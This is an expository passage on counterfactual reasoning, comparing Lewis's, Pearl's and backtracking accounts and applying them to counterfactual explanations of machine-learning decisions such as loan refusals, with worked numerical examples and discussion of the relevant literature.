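The authors do not require a particular backtracking conditional, but they suggest three properties it might have. *Preference for closeness* means that, for any actual values u, the single most probable counterfactual values are also u, so we should expect no change unless an antecedent forces one. *Symmetry* means that P_B(u\* | u) = P_B(u | u\*), so going from one set of values to another is as probable as going back. They find this natural because it treats neither world as special in advance. *Decomposability* means that each counterfactual variable depends only on its own actual counterpart.

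One way to build a backtracking conditional is to choose a distance d(u\*, u) between the counterfactual values u\* and the actual values u, and make P_B(u\* | u) proportional to exp(−d(u\*, u)). The probability then falls as the distance grows, so closeness holds. If d is half the sum of the squared differences, each divided by a variance for that variable, we get normal distributions centred on the actual values, which are also symmetric.

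At the other extreme, we could set P_B(u\* | u) = P(u\*), so that only the general probability of the background conditions matters, not how close they are to the actual ones. A compromise makes the probability proportional to P(u\*)^α × exp(−β d(u\*, u)), where α sets the weight given to what is generally likely and β the weight given to what actually happened.

### Had Y been 3

The earlier model, with X := U_X, Y := X + U_Y and Z := X + Y + U_Z, shows how much depends on this choice. The actual exogenous values were U_X = 1, U_Y = 1 and U_Z = −1, so Y and Z were both 2. What would Z have been if Y had been 3?

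With the equations in place, X and U_Y must add up to 3 instead of 2. Infinitely many pairs do. If we leave U_Z at −1, three simple options are:

| What absorbs the change | X | U_Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| U_Y alone | 1 | 2 | 1 + 3 − 1 = 3 |
| X alone, through U_X | 2 | 1 | 2 + 3 − 1 = 4 |
| X and U_Y equally | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 + 3 − 1 = 3.5 |

When the whole change comes from U_Y, Z is 3, as it was with an intervention. When some of it comes from X, Z is higher, because X affects Z directly as well as through Y.

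Von Kügelgen and colleagues choose among these using normal distributions centred on the actual values. Let r be the variance of U_X\* divided by the variance of U_Y\*, so a large r means X is relatively free to change. X then averages 1 + r/(1 + r), and Z averages 3 + r/(1 + r). If the variances are equal, r is 1 and Z averages 3.5. Z's average approaches 3 as r approaches 0, and 4 as r becomes very large. If the variance of U_Y\* is three times that of U_X\*, Z averages 3.25.

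These are averages, whereas Pearl's method gives exactly 3. The observations determine every actual exogenous value, but the counterfactual values remain uncertain. If all three variances are 1, Z has an average of 3.5 and a variance of 1.5.

If we ignored the actual values altogether, we would be back to conditioning, and Z would average 4.5. It is hard to accept that what actually happened makes no difference to what would have happened instead.

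The backtracking conditional therefore serves much the same purpose as Lewis's similarity ordering and raises a similar difficulty, because someone has to decide how readily each background condition could have been different. Although we can observe how U_X varies from case to case, we never observe an actual case together with its counterfactual version.

### Where backtracking gives no answer, or the same answer

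An intervention can always make its antecedent true, but backtracking sometimes can't. If a model contains the equation Y := X, with no exogenous variable, no background conditions could make Y differ from X. In the firing squad, both riflemen always do what the captain signals, so the antecedent "had A fired and B not fired" contradicts the model's laws and has no solution. The loan example avoids this problem because savings have an unexplained remainder that can account for any difference.

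Backtracking also cannot always tell apart models with different causal arrows. Von Kügelgen and colleagues compare three models of X and Y with a single exogenous variable, U:

- X causes Y: X := U and Y := X.
- Y causes X: Y := U and X := Y.
- U causes both: X := U and Y := U.

In all three models, X and Y both equal U. If Y had been different, U would have been different, and so would X. Interventions distinguish the models, because setting Y changes X only in the second and setting X changes Y only in the first.

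In general, if two models give the same endogenous values for every set of exogenous values, they agree on every backtracking counterfactual, whichever backtracking conditional we choose. We saw another such pair when we replaced the equation for Z with Z := 2X + U_Y + U_Z. That changed Pearl's answer to "had Y been 3" from 3 to 2, but the backtracking answers are still 3, 4 and 3.5.

Someone who wants to know what causes what therefore needs interventions. For other purposes this limit can help, because we can backtrack without knowing all the arrows. The authors suggest that backtracking suits questions about how an outcome came about, including why a trained model produced a particular output. They see it as a complement to Pearl's account, and experiments suggest that people use both kinds of reasoning.

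### Combining the two kinds of change

If both kinds of change are sometimes reasonable, a single calculation could allow for both. Von Kügelgen and colleagues sketch one by giving each endogenous variable V a switch, R. When R has the value "obs", for "observational", V follows its usual equation. When R has any other value, V takes that value instead. The switches count as exogenous variables, so the backtracking conditional now also includes the probability that each equation fails.

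If every switch stays at "obs", the method gives ordinary backtracking. If we set the switch for X to a chosen value, leave the others at "obs" and keep the other exogenous variables at their actual values, the method gives Pearl's intervention. Between these extremes, an equation can fail in some possible worlds and the background can change in others. The method then allows the antecedent that A fired and B did not, because one rifleman's switch can override his equation.

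We can apply this to the firing squad with invented numbers. Given what actually happened, suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the court would not have ordered the execution in the counterfactual world, and an independent 8 per cent chance that A would not have fired whatever the captain did, perhaps because his rifle jammed. No other equation can fail. The chance that A does not fire is then 1 − 0.98 × 0.92, or 9.84 per cent. The prisoner lives only if there was no order, so the chance that he would have lived if A had not fired is 2/9.84, or about 20 per cent. If we swap the 2 and 8 per cent, it is about 81 per cent. On Pearl's account the prisoner would certainly have died, whereas pure backtracking implies that he would certainly have lived.

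Tyrus Fisher proposed a stricter combination in 2017. He applies Hiddleston's rule whenever some change in the background can make the antecedent true. He breaks equations only when no such change can, and then as few as possible. This reverses Lewis's priorities, since Lewis would accept a small miracle to avoid changing the whole past. On Fisher's rule the prisoner lives, however unlikely the court was to spare him and however often rifles jam. Von Kügelgen and colleagues can take these likelihoods into account, but only if someone can say how likely a rifle is to jam compared with the court changing its mind.

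## How is a counterfactual explanation of an output computed?

We had to invent the chance that a rifle would jam in order to combine broken laws with a changed past in the firing squad example. A lender explaining a refusal doesn't need such a guess, because it can run altered applications through its trained model. Each alteration is an input edit, which changes some of the model's inputs and leaves the rest unchanged. A counterfactual explanation reports an input edit that changes the output. Many edits do this, so the lender also needs a rule for choosing one.

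### Searching for another input

For Wachter and colleagues, the ideal edit changes the values as little as possible. They wanted the explanation to help people understand a decision, contest it or apply again. An applicant who learns that a low income led to the refusal can check whether the lender had the right figure, without searching through all the data the lender holds. An applicant whose figures are correct gets a target for the next application, provided the lender still uses the same model. Wachter and colleagues suggest that lenders could agree to approve anyone who meets the target within a set period.

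They read European data protection law as not requiring organisations to explain individual decisions, but proposed that organisations explain them anyway, whether favourable or not. The law has since moved closer to their proposal. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a credit-scoring case, the EU's Court of Justice held that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. It added that merely handing over an algorithm would not be a concise and intelligible explanation.

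The search for an edit borrows its techniques from training. To train a neural network, developers adjust its weights, the numbers inside it, until its outputs are close to the correct answers in the data. Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the input instead. They look for the input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the actual input, f is the trained model, and y′ is the output we want. The distance function d measures how far x′ is from x. The squared term is large when the model's output for x′ is far from y′, and λ sets the weight of that term relative to the distance.

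In the loan example, f has to be the applicant's score rather than the yes-or-no decision, because most small edits leave the decision unchanged and so don't show which direction to search in. The score, income plus five times savings, is now 200 and has to reach 225. Suppose d adds up the changes in income and savings. The best input then has savings of 29.8 and a score of 224 when λ is 0.1, and savings of 29.98 and a score of 224.9 when λ is 1. The search therefore repeats the calculation with larger values of λ until the score is close enough. It still stops slightly short of 225, so the lender has to check that the figure in its letter would get the loan approved.

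With a more complicated model, the search can get stuck at an input that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues start the search from several random inputs and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

Many other methods explain a decision by fitting a simpler model, such as a straight line, to the trained model's behaviour near the applicant's input. Wachter and colleagues tried this on a function of one variable and found that the line could slope up or down, depending on how wide a range it was fitted to. They compare the problem to pointing a driver north, which is enough for a short trip, but a road that starts out northwards may double back. None of their lines led to an input with a score of −10 or below, whereas a counterfactual explanation gives one, 2.15.

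### Which change is nearest?

The loan applicant can reach 225 by raising income alone to 100 or savings alone to 30. Raising savings is the smaller change by raw difference, 5 compared with 25 for income. But an extra $5,000 in savings could be more unusual among the lender's customers than an extra $25,000 in income.

Wachter and colleagues therefore divide the change in each feature by its median absolute deviation, which measures how much the feature varies in the data. To calculate it, we find the median value, work out how far each person is from it, and take the median of those distances. If five people have savings of 23, 24, 25, 26 and 40, the median is 25, the distances are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 15, and the deviation is 1. The person with 40 has no more effect than someone with 27 would, whereas a standard deviation would be much larger because of them. The distance between two inputs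 is the sum over all features k:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Here are the two edits under three ways of measuring distance, with invented deviations:

| Distance | Income to 100 | Savings to 30 | Nearer edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | 25 | 5 | savings |
| Deviations of 10 for income and 1 for savings | 2.5 | 5 | income |
| Deviations of 10 for income and 3 for savings | 2.5 | 1.7 | savings |

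The applicant and the trained model are the same in every row, and both counterfactuals are always true of the model, so the choice of distance determines which one is given as the explanation. The last two rows differ only in how much other people's savings vary, so two lenders with identical models could send identical applicants different letters. With this approval rule, the income counterfactual is nearer whenever the deviation of income is more than five times that of savings.

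Summing absolute differences also tends to confine the change to a few features, which makes the explanation easier to follow. If we minimised the sum of the squared raw differences instead, the best edit would raise income by about 0.96 and savings by about 4.81, because one large change adds more to a sum of squares than several small ones do.

The formula fails when more than half the people share the same value of a feature, since the deviation is then zero. This happens with almost any yes-or-no feature, so users need another weight for those features. Wachter and colleagues offer the distance only as a sensible first choice, to be adapted to the people and the task.

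### Law students and diabetes patients

Wachter and colleagues show in experiments how much the distance matters on real data. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. Even this network has 941 weights, too many to explain one by one. For each of five students, they asked what would have led the network to predict a score of 0, the score of an average student.

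At first, the search treated race as a number like any other. The data recorded it as 0 for white students and 1 for Black students, but the answers included values such as 0.3 and −1.0. They then ran the search twice for each student, once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the nearer answer. For a white student with a slightly above-average prediction, this gave:

| Distance | Earlier grades | Entrance exam |
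|---|---|---|
| (Actual values) | 3.1 | 39.0 |
| Squared differences | 1.5 | 38.4 |
| Squared differences, adjusted for each feature's spread | 3.0 | 34.0 |
| Absolute differences, divided by median absolute deviation | 3.1 | 34.0 |

Earlier grades cover a much smaller range than exam scores, so without an adjustment even a drastic change in grades counts as small. The first distance gave another student earlier grades of −1.6 and a third student 8.4. With the last distance, earlier grades stayed the same for all five students.

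The explanations for the two Black students changed their race as well as their exam score. One of these students would have had an average prediction if they had been white and had scored 33.5 instead of 28. This is evidence that the network's prediction depended on race. But the explanations for the three white students, from the same network, did not mention race. A feature's absence from an explanation therefore doesn't show that the feature made no difference.

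Asher, Paul and Russell (2020), in *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, give an example of how this could mislead a loan applicant. A bank tells a woman who earns €50,000 that she would have got the loan if she earned €100,000. This could be true even if she would also have got it on €50,000 had she been a man. The bank would then have left out the counterfactual that matters more to someone who wants to contest the decision.

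Wachter and colleagues also trained a network to estimate the risk of diabetes in women of Pima heritage, using eight features such as age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. They looked for feature values that would have given each woman a risk score of 0.5, keeping every feature within its range in the training data. Usually only one or two features had to change. One woman would have scored 0.5 with a serum insulin level of 154.3, and another with a plasma glucose concentration of 158.3 and an insulin level of 160.5. Wachter and colleagues compare these statements to the risk factors that doctors already quote to patients, but the statements describe how the network's estimate depends on its inputs, not how a patient's body would respond to treatment.

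### Varied and plausible changes

A single explanation can be true but of little use if it mentions only facts the applicant cannot change, when a change the applicant could make would also have altered the output. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving several varied explanations, a requirement that later authors call diversity.

A nearby input may also be one that no real person or object would have. Researchers who try to fool image classifiers use nearly the same calculation as Wachter and colleagues. They look for the smallest change to a picture that changes its label, and often find one that people can barely see. Wachter and colleagues think this happens because the altered picture lies slightly outside the space of real images. They conclude that an explanation should describe a possible world as well as a close one, and that counterfactual explanations of images would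 not be reliable until researchers could describe that space better.

Later methods mostly keep the two-part calculation and change the second part to meet further demands. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, define three:

- Plausibility: the edited input resembles real cases with the desired outcome. A refused applicant who follows the advice should end up with a credit profile like those of people who repaid their loans.
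- Actionability: the edit respects practical limits. A young applicant cannot become older overnight.
- Faithfulness: the edited input is consistent with what the model has learned about the data.

They warn that pursuing one demand can harm another. For example, a search that accepts only plausible inputs can hide that tiny, meaningless edits would also change the model's output. They therefore change the model by repeatedly generating counterfactual inputs during training and penalising it when these differ from real examples with the desired outcome. They also use unfinished results of the search to make the model harder to fool. In their experiments, this reduced the counterfactuals' implausibility by up to 90 per cent. When some features could not change, it also reduced the size of the change needed to reach a different output by 19 per cent on average. But this method doesn't explain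 why an existing model refused someone, since the new model may decide differently.

### Listing every nearest case

Searches of this kind return a nearby input, but they do not guarantee that it is the nearest or find others at the same distance. Both limits matter on Lewis's account because a counterfactual must hold at all the closest worlds. Asher and colleagues formalize the connection to Lewis's account by treating every possible input as a world and the distance as the similarity ordering. They prove that, if the features can describe the inputs precisely enough, a counterfactual about the output is true exactly when a smallest edit of the right kind produces that output.

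Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, work through a small case. A classifier has three inputs, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 or if x₃ is 1, and otherwise it outputs 0. The actual input is (1, 0, 0), so the output is 0. They measure distance by the number of features that differ, which makes three inputs equally close:

- (0, 0, 0), with output 0
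- (1, 1, 0), with output 1
- (1, 0, 1), with output 1

Two of these change the output, so the strict closest-world explanation is "if x₂ or x₃ had been 1, the output would have been 1".

"If x₂ had been 1, the output would have been 1" is also true on Lewis's account. It is incomplete only as an answer to how the input would have differed if the output had been 1, because x₃ changed instead in one of the closest worlds with that output. Lewis's account does not always allow this step from "x₂ or x₃" to "x₂" alone, but it does here because the two cases are equally close.

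The list can be very long, or even infinite. If we measure distance in the loan example by the number of changed features, every income of 100 or more gives a nearest approved application, and so does every savings balance of 30 or more. We can summarise these cases as "income at least 100 or savings at least 30", but a complicated model may have no such summary. Even when the number of nearest cases is finite, it can grow exponentially with the number of features, and finding the smallest formula equivalent to the list is itself a hard problem.

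Even proving that a single edit is the nearest can be difficult. We can check that the edit changes the output by running the model once, but we also have to show that no smaller edit does. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) prove that this second check is co-NP-complete when the model is a logical formula. Roughly, this means that the worst cases are as hard as proving that a formula has no solution.

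### Changes with a guarantee

Ignatiev and colleagues propose a conjunctive explanation, which avoids the list. It specifies which features change and to what values, which must keep their actual values, and which can take any value. In the small example, one explanation is that if x₂ had been 1 and x₁ had stayed at 1, the output would have been 1 whatever x₃ was. Another is that if x₃ had been 1, the output would have been 1 whatever the other two were.

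The calculation starts by allowing every feature to change, then goes through the features one at a time. For each feature, a program that reasons about the model checks whether the output could still differ if that feature kept its actual value. If so, the feature keeps that value. The result is a set of changes from which none can be dropped, and an input that has the new output.

In the second stage, the program starts from that input and checks, for each unchanged feature, whether the output would stay the same whatever value the feature took. From (1, 1, 0), it cannot free x₁ to vary, because (0, 1, 0) has output 0. It can free x₃, because the output is 1 whenever x₁ and x₂ are both 1. The number of checks grows in proportion to the number of features, though a single check can be slow for a complicated model.

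A distance function isn't necessary, but someone may still have to choose between explanations. In the loan example, savings of 30 are enough only if income stays at 75 or more. Savings of 45 would earn the loan at any income, since 5 × 45 is already 225. An applicant with an insecure job might prefer to aim for 45, although it is much further away.

Ignatiev and colleagues tested conjunctive and closest-world explanations on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets. They tried closest-world explanations only on tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees, because the trees divide the possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Of the closest-world searches, 428 did not finish within the five-minute limit. The rest found between 1 and 17,697 nearest cases, with a median of 19. The searches for conjunctive explanations all finished and took 2.1 seconds on average, compared with at least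 52 seconds for closest-world explanations.

They also compared conjunctive explanations with three methods that return a single altered input, on the tree ensembles and on small neural networks:

| Method | Correct results, trees | Features changed, trees | Correct results, networks | Features changed, networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | 3,755 | 2.0 | 3,755 | 2.1 |
| DiCE | 3,754 | 2.3 | 3,755 | 2.1 |
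| Growing Spheres | 3,755 | 3.5 | 3,692 | 9.8 |
| Wachter and colleagues' method | 3,461 | 20.6 | 3,357 | 20.1 |

The numbers of changed features are averages. The last row is partly a result of how Ignatiev and colleagues set up the test. They used a version of the method that scales every feature to run from 0 to 1, instead of dividing by the median absolute deviation, and set it to look for an input that the model would assign to the new class with a probability of 1. The method also minimises the total size of the changes rather than their number. Ignatiev and colleagues warn against reading the results as a general ranking. Still, many of the method's changes were unnecessary. In 99 per cent of its results for tree ensembles, some of the changed features could have taken any value without affecting the new output, and in those results about half of the changed features were unnecessary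 in this way.

The guarantees were much broader for tree ensembles than for neural networks. On average, 58 per cent of the features in a tree ensemble could take any value, compared with 17 per cent in a network. For about a fifth of the network predictions, the guarantee covered only the altered input. When Ignatiev and colleagues looked for an input that, like the savings of 45, was further from the point where the output changes, that share fell to about an eighth.

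### Demands that conflict

Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can always meet all three demands a lender might make of an explanation: that it exists, that it mentions only what would have to be different, and that it works whatever else is true of the applicant. They consider nine possible requirements for explanations and identify seven impossible combinations.

A simple case shows why this one fails. Suppose a lender approves people only if they are employed and resident in the country, and refuses an applicant who is employed but not resident. Becoming resident is the only change that could help. But the lender also refuses unemployed residents, so "had you been resident" does not by itself guarantee approval. Conjunctive explanations avoid the problem by adding that the applicant must stay employed, which is not a change. Wachter and colleagues avoid it by guaranteeing the result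 only if everything else stays the same. Amgoud and Cooper prove that any method that picks the nearest input gives only this weaker guarantee, whichever distance it uses.

The same lender cannot send everyone it refuses a standard letter that lists only changes. It refuses some residents and some non-residents, and some people with jobs and some without, so whatever the letter recommended would already be true of someone the lender had refused.

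Amgoud and Cooper distinguish five types of explanation, some of which say only which of the applicant's current values would have to change, without specifying new ones. They imagine a program that suggests the beach whenever it is hot and never otherwise. "If it had not been hot, the suggestion would have been different" is true whatever the weather would have been instead, so it covers every alternative in a few words. They argue that people would find such explanations easier, citing research that people prefer short ones. But these explanations often do not exist. In the loan example, "Had your income not been $75,000, you would have been approved" is false because the model would also refuse the applicant with an income of $74,000.

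## Is altering an input an intervention or a step to a nearby world?

Researchers disagree about whether the search for an input edit follows Pearl or Lewis. Wachter and colleagues consider their method closer to Pearl's "mini-surgeries" than to Lewis's "miracles", because it changes the values of chosen variables. Yet they define an ideal explanation in terms of a closest possible world, which is Lewis's idea. Von Kügelgen and colleagues think the method is neither an intervention in Pearl's sense nor backtracking, because it keeps every unmentioned feature at its actual value, even when the changed features would have affected that value.

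The answer depends largely on whether the counterfactual describes the lender's trained model or the applicant's finances. The accounts of Lewis, Pearl and the backtrackers are easiest to compare on the trained model alone.

### When the accounts agree

Suppose we make no claims about how income affects savings, and treat every input as exogenous. The causal model is then very simple:

- Xᵢ := Uᵢ for each input
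- Y := f(X₁, …, Xₙ)

What would the output have been if some of the inputs had taken new values? We can work this out in three ways:

- **Intervention:** We replace the equations for those inputs with the new values. The other inputs keep their equations and their exogenous values, so they stay the same.
- **Closest world:** We treat each possible input as a world, as Asher and colleagues do, and measure distance by adding up a separate term for each feature. The antecedent already requires the new values. Changing anything else would only add to the distance, so the closest world leaves the other inputs alone.
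- **Minimal backtracking:** We keep all the equations and change as little as possible in the background. Since each input equals its own exogenous variable, only the exogenous variables for the edited inputs have to change.

Each time, we apply f to the same edited input. If savings had been 30, for example, income would still have been 75, the score would have been 225, and the trained model would have approved the loan. Von Kügelgen and colleagues' version of backtracking gives probabilities instead of a single answer, but its most probable answer is the same if each exogenous variable depends only on its actual counterpart and is most likely to keep its actual value.

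The agreement depends on how we measure distance. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also allow distances that account for features that tend to vary together. Suppose savings have a variance of 25 and income a variance of 100, with a covariance of 30 between them. Under such a distance, the nearest input with savings of 30 has an income of 81, because each extra dollar of savings goes with 30/25 = 1.2 extra dollars of income. The score is 81 + 150 = 231, whereas an intervention still gives 225.

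It also depends on treating the inputs as independent. Asher and colleagues assume this in their simplest case, and they also assume that the features include everything causally relevant. They admit that both assumptions are false for typical learning algorithms.

For the trained model alone, we don't have to choose between breaking a law and changing the past, because the lender can enter 30 in the savings box and run the model again. The letter's counterfactual is about the original application, and Lewis's account would still need a small miracle to change the number on that form. But f depends only on its inputs, so its output for 30 would be the same wherever the miracle happened, or if the past had been different instead. If the lender has kept the same version of the model, a test run today shows what the original run would have produced with 30 in the box.

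### Two uses of closeness

Lewis starts from an antecedent, such as "had your savings been 30", and uses closeness to work out what else would have been true. Wachter and colleagues start from the output they want and use closeness to choose the antecedent. Their definition then keeps all the other inputs at their actual values, so they don't need closeness to work out what else would have been true.

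Two lenders can use different distance functions and both tell the applicant the truth, because the choice of distance function only affects which true counterfactual the search selects for the letter. On Lewis's account, by contrast, a different similarity ordering can make a true counterfactual false.

The search itself answers another question: what would the input have been if the output had been different? This is a backtracking question, since it reasons from an effect to its causes. Pearl's method gives an unhelpful answer, because intervening on the output replaces the approval rule with Y := approved and leaves income and savings at 75 and 25. Lewis's default ordering probably does no better, since a small miracle could flip a bit in the lender's computer just before it records the decision, so that the same application succeeds. For a useful answer, we have to keep the trained model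 as it is and change its input, just as a backtracker keeps the laws and changes earlier conditions.

Wachter and colleagues' comparison with Pearl therefore fits the counterfactual they give the applicant, and the idea of a closest world describes how they find that counterfactual.

### The most probable input

Von Kügelgen and colleagues give a formula for the backtracking question. Suppose the actual input x produced the output y, and we want to know why the output was not y\*. We look for the counterfactual input x\* that satisfies

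x\* ∈ arg max P_B(x\* | y\*, x, y)

The right-hand side is the input, or inputs, to which the backtracking conditional assigns the highest probability, given the other output y\* and what actually happened. We can then say that x rather than x\* explains why the output was y rather than y\*.

When every input is exogenous and its probability is proportional to exp(−d(x\*, x)), the most probable input with output y\* is the nearest one. Searching for the nearest edit is then a special case of backtracking. The two methods give different results only when the causal model also describes the applicant.

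The loan example shows the difference if we measure distance with squared differences and give each exogenous variable the same variance. If income and savings are both exogenous, the most probable approved application has an income of about 75.96 and savings of about 29.81. If savings follow the savings rule, the exogenous variables are income and the unexplained remainder of savings. The most probable approved applicant then has an income of 77 and a remainder of 6.5, so savings are 0.3 × 77 + 6.5 = 29.6 and the score is 77 + 148 = 225. Income accounts for more of the change in the second case because every extra dollar of income also adds 30 cents to savings.

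Both answers change every input a little, which would make a poor explanation in a model with hundreds of features. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore suggest limiting how many features may change and accepting only changes above a chosen probability. Requiring all the other features to keep their actual values gives a variant of Wachter and colleagues' original method.

They recommend backtracking for people who want to understand or contest a decision, and interventions for recourse. One reason is that the training data alone are not enough to determine what would happen under an intervention. Another is that backtracking keeps the equations intact, so the altered inputs stay closer to the kinds of cases in the data. But the lender still has to choose the backtracking conditional, and this choice can hide as much as the choice of a distance function.

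### What the nearest edit leaves out

In *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, the philosopher Sam Baron (2023) asks whether counterfactual explanations tell people what caused an output. He means causes within the trained model, not in the applicant's life. He uses Woodward's definition of a direct cause, which counts an input as a cause if some possible change to it would change the output while the other inputs stayed fixed.

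Baron argues that a counterfactual explanation always identifies some cause. If the edit changes a single feature, that feature meets the definition of a cause. If it changes twenty, perhaps none would have been enough alone, but we can treat all twenty as one variable, and changing that variable changes the output. He calls each of the twenty features a part of a cause.

This definition of a part is too broad. Suppose an edit raises savings to 30 and also changes the applicant's suburb, which the trained model ignores. Changing both alters the decision, and changing the suburb alone does not, so by Baron's definition the suburb is part of a cause.

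If the search finds the nearest edit that gets the loan approved, that edit contains no unnecessary changes. Suppose an edit changes the applicant's suburb, but the loan is still approved when we change the suburb back. The edit without the new suburb is closer to the original application, so the edit with it was not the nearest. A search may not find the nearest edit, so a lender should check whether any of the changes can be undone with the loan still approved.

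More worryingly, Baron concludes that the explanation may leave out other causes. He imagines Alex, who suspects that a bank refused him a loan because of his race. The bank has deliberately built a distance function that always places a change of race further away than any other change. The bank's explanations will then never mention race if some other change could also have secured the loan.

Suppose the form in the loan example also has a yes-or-no field for race, and one answer is worth 25 points. The applicant gave the other answer and scored 200. Changing that answer would raise the score to 225, and so would raising savings to 30. With a median absolute deviation of 3 for savings, the change in savings has a distance of 5/3, or about 1.7. The lender's letter will therefore mention race if the lender counts a change of race as 1, and savings if it counts that change as 2, although the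 trained model scores the applicant the same way in both cases.

This could happen at an honest bank too, since someone usually has to choose the weight of a yes-or-no feature by hand. And as Baron points out, methods that consider only changes a person could realistically make will leave out race.

### A complete list or a chosen question

Baron proposes giving people two lists. The first would contain every cause of the output, including features that matter only in combination, and would help someone contest the decision. The second would contain practical changes for someone who wants to apply again. Since the first list could be enormous, he suggests a searchable database.

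Even compiling the list could be difficult. With 20 features there are 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) groups of features to check, and each group can take many combinations of values. Baron leaves open whether this is feasible.

The list might also include too much, because any possible value counts, however extreme. In another of Baron's examples, Sara owes $200,000, and her debt might count as a cause even if she could have got the loan only by owing nothing. If a model adds up weighted inputs that have no upper or lower limits, every feature with a nonzero weight is a cause of every refusal. People could then learn from the list which features the model uses, but not which mattered most. This is less of a problem for race, since there are only a few recorded values to try and any effect could be grounds for complaint.

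Asher and colleagues require only that the bank in their example reveal any prejudicial factor that affected the applicant. If race made a difference, for instance, the bank would have to say that a white applicant with the same salary would have got the loan.

Another option is to let applicants choose the antecedent instead of using a distance function to find one. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. Alex could submit the same application with only his race changed, and one run would answer his question. If race made a difference only at a higher income, he would need to try that combination as well.

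This works well for someone who already has a suspicion, but an applicant without one could use up every attempt on income and savings. Huang and Grote are also pessimistic about how much counterfactual explanations can help people contest a decision. They consider such explanations an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation, and point out that the information people need may be too complex or lie outside what a counterfactual explanation can provide.

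### The interventionist criticism

An applicant who wants a different decision next time has to act in the world, where changing one feature may affect another. Beckers (2022) therefore argues in *Causal Explanations and XAI* (explainable AI) that explanations meant to guide action require a causal model of the applicant's circumstances as well as the trained model. According to von Kügelgen and colleagues, Beckers criticises Wachter's method for abandoning Pearl's interventionist reading of counterfactuals.

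Beckers adapts the loan example by replacing the unexplained part of savings with an initial deposit. People with savings above $1 million also take out a safety deposit box. A model trained on past cases might learn that everyone with a box gets a loan. That prediction would be accurate, but it would be absurd to advise someone to take out a box to get a loan.

The advice is absurd only because the bank decides by income and savings, while the trained model just predicts the bank's decisions. If the bank let the model decide, taking out a box would secure the loan. Editing the box field would then correctly show how taking out a box changes the decision, even though the model had learned a foolish rule.

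In another case, an applicant has an income of $50,000 and an initial deposit of $25,000. These lead to savings of $40,000, enough for the loan. Someone tells the applicant that this income and deposit are sufficient. The applicant concludes that there is no need for such high savings, spends $20,000, and is refused. Beckers therefore thinks an explanation should also specify which variables must be left alone.

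Beckers distinguishes leaving a variable alone from holding it fixed. If we leave savings alone, they follow income, but to hold them fixed we have to intervene on them. Applied to a person, Wachter and colleagues' definition amounts to intervening on every input at once, which seems a better description of input edits than "neither". Such an intervention changes the values that the explanation mentions and prevents the others from responding. If income had been 85 and we had left savings alone, they would have risen to 28 and the applicant would have got the loan. If we had held savings at 25, the score would have been 210, which is too low.

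Beckers observes that inputs are rarely causally independent. He shows that when they are independent, several different notions of causation and explanation become indistinguishable. His criticism is persuasive for anyone who uses an input edit as advice. But he also considers measures of association appropriate for explaining the trained model's own behaviour, and Baron's causal approach is better for that purpose. If two features always occur together in the data, no measure of association can separate them, but we can find out which one the model uses by editing one and leaving the other unchanged.

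### Comparing with the population

Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, combine ideas from Lewis and Pearl. They adopt Lewis's view that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history, and use Pearl's causal models to calculate that information. They compare the person whose outcome is being explained with others drawn at random from the population, rather than with the nearest case in which the outcome would have been different.

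They choose a set of features and give the applicant another person's values for them, while keeping the applicant's own exogenous values. They subtract the resulting outcome from the actual one and average the difference over the population. To divide the total among the features, they change the features one at a time in every possible order and average what each contributes. This is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a payoff among players.

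Suppose that the average person in the loan example has an income of 85 and savings of 28, and so a score of 225. The applicant's score of 200 is 25 below that. The method divides this shortfall differently depending on the causal model:

| Causal model | Points lost through income | Points lost through savings |
|---|---|---|
| Income and savings both exogenous | 10 | 15 |
| Savings follow income | 17.5 | 7.5 |

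In the second row, if we change income first, savings also rise to 28 and income accounts for all 25 points. If we change savings first, they account for 15 points and income for the other 10. Averaging the two orders gives the figures in the table. The trained model is the same in both rows, but income gets more of the blame when we include its effect on savings.

Lee and colleagues tested the new method on two image classifiers that recognise handwritten digits. In the training images, colour was strongly correlated with the digit, except that every zero was white. One classifier was given the colour images and the other only greyscale versions, so it could not use colour. A popular method based on associations gave the same results for both. A method based on interventions correctly showed that colour had no effect on the greyscale classifier, but it also indicated that colour affected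 how the other classifier recognised white zeros. The new method told the classifiers apart, and its estimates for the zeros were consistent with colour having no effect.

A bank could not use a distance function to keep race out of these explanations, but the mix of people in the population could make race look unimportant. Suppose Alex's answer to the race question lowers his score by 25 points and affects nothing else. If 95 per cent of people gave the same answer, a random comparison would change his answer only one time in 20, and race would account for 1.25 points. If only 5 per cent gave it, race would account for 23.75. Lee and colleagues intend unusual causes to count for more, because psychological research suggests that people prefer them in explanations. That is less suitable for someone contesting a decision, because the trained model deducted 25 points for that answer in both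 cases.

The method also needs more than observational data, because Lee and colleagues prove that when all the variables are binary, observations alone give no information about the size of these attributions. A lender can run as many altered inputs as it likes through a trained model, but it has to make causal assumptions about the applicant's finances.

### Changing the record or the person

When Alex tests whether race affected his application, he changes an entry on a form. If a bank says that a woman would have got the loan had she been a man, it can directly test only a form that records her as male. Neither test needs a theory of race or sex. If changing only that entry changes the decision, the trained model uses the entry.

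The test has a serious limitation. If the bank deleted the field, the trained model might still use the applicant's postcode, or a combination of features that picks out the same people. Asher and colleagues allow for this by treating a factor as potentially prejudicial even if it is only implicit in a combination of recorded features. On Baron's account, Alex would receive a complete list of causes, including the postcode, and an assurance that there were no others. That assurance would be true of the inputs, but it could mislead him about the part race played.

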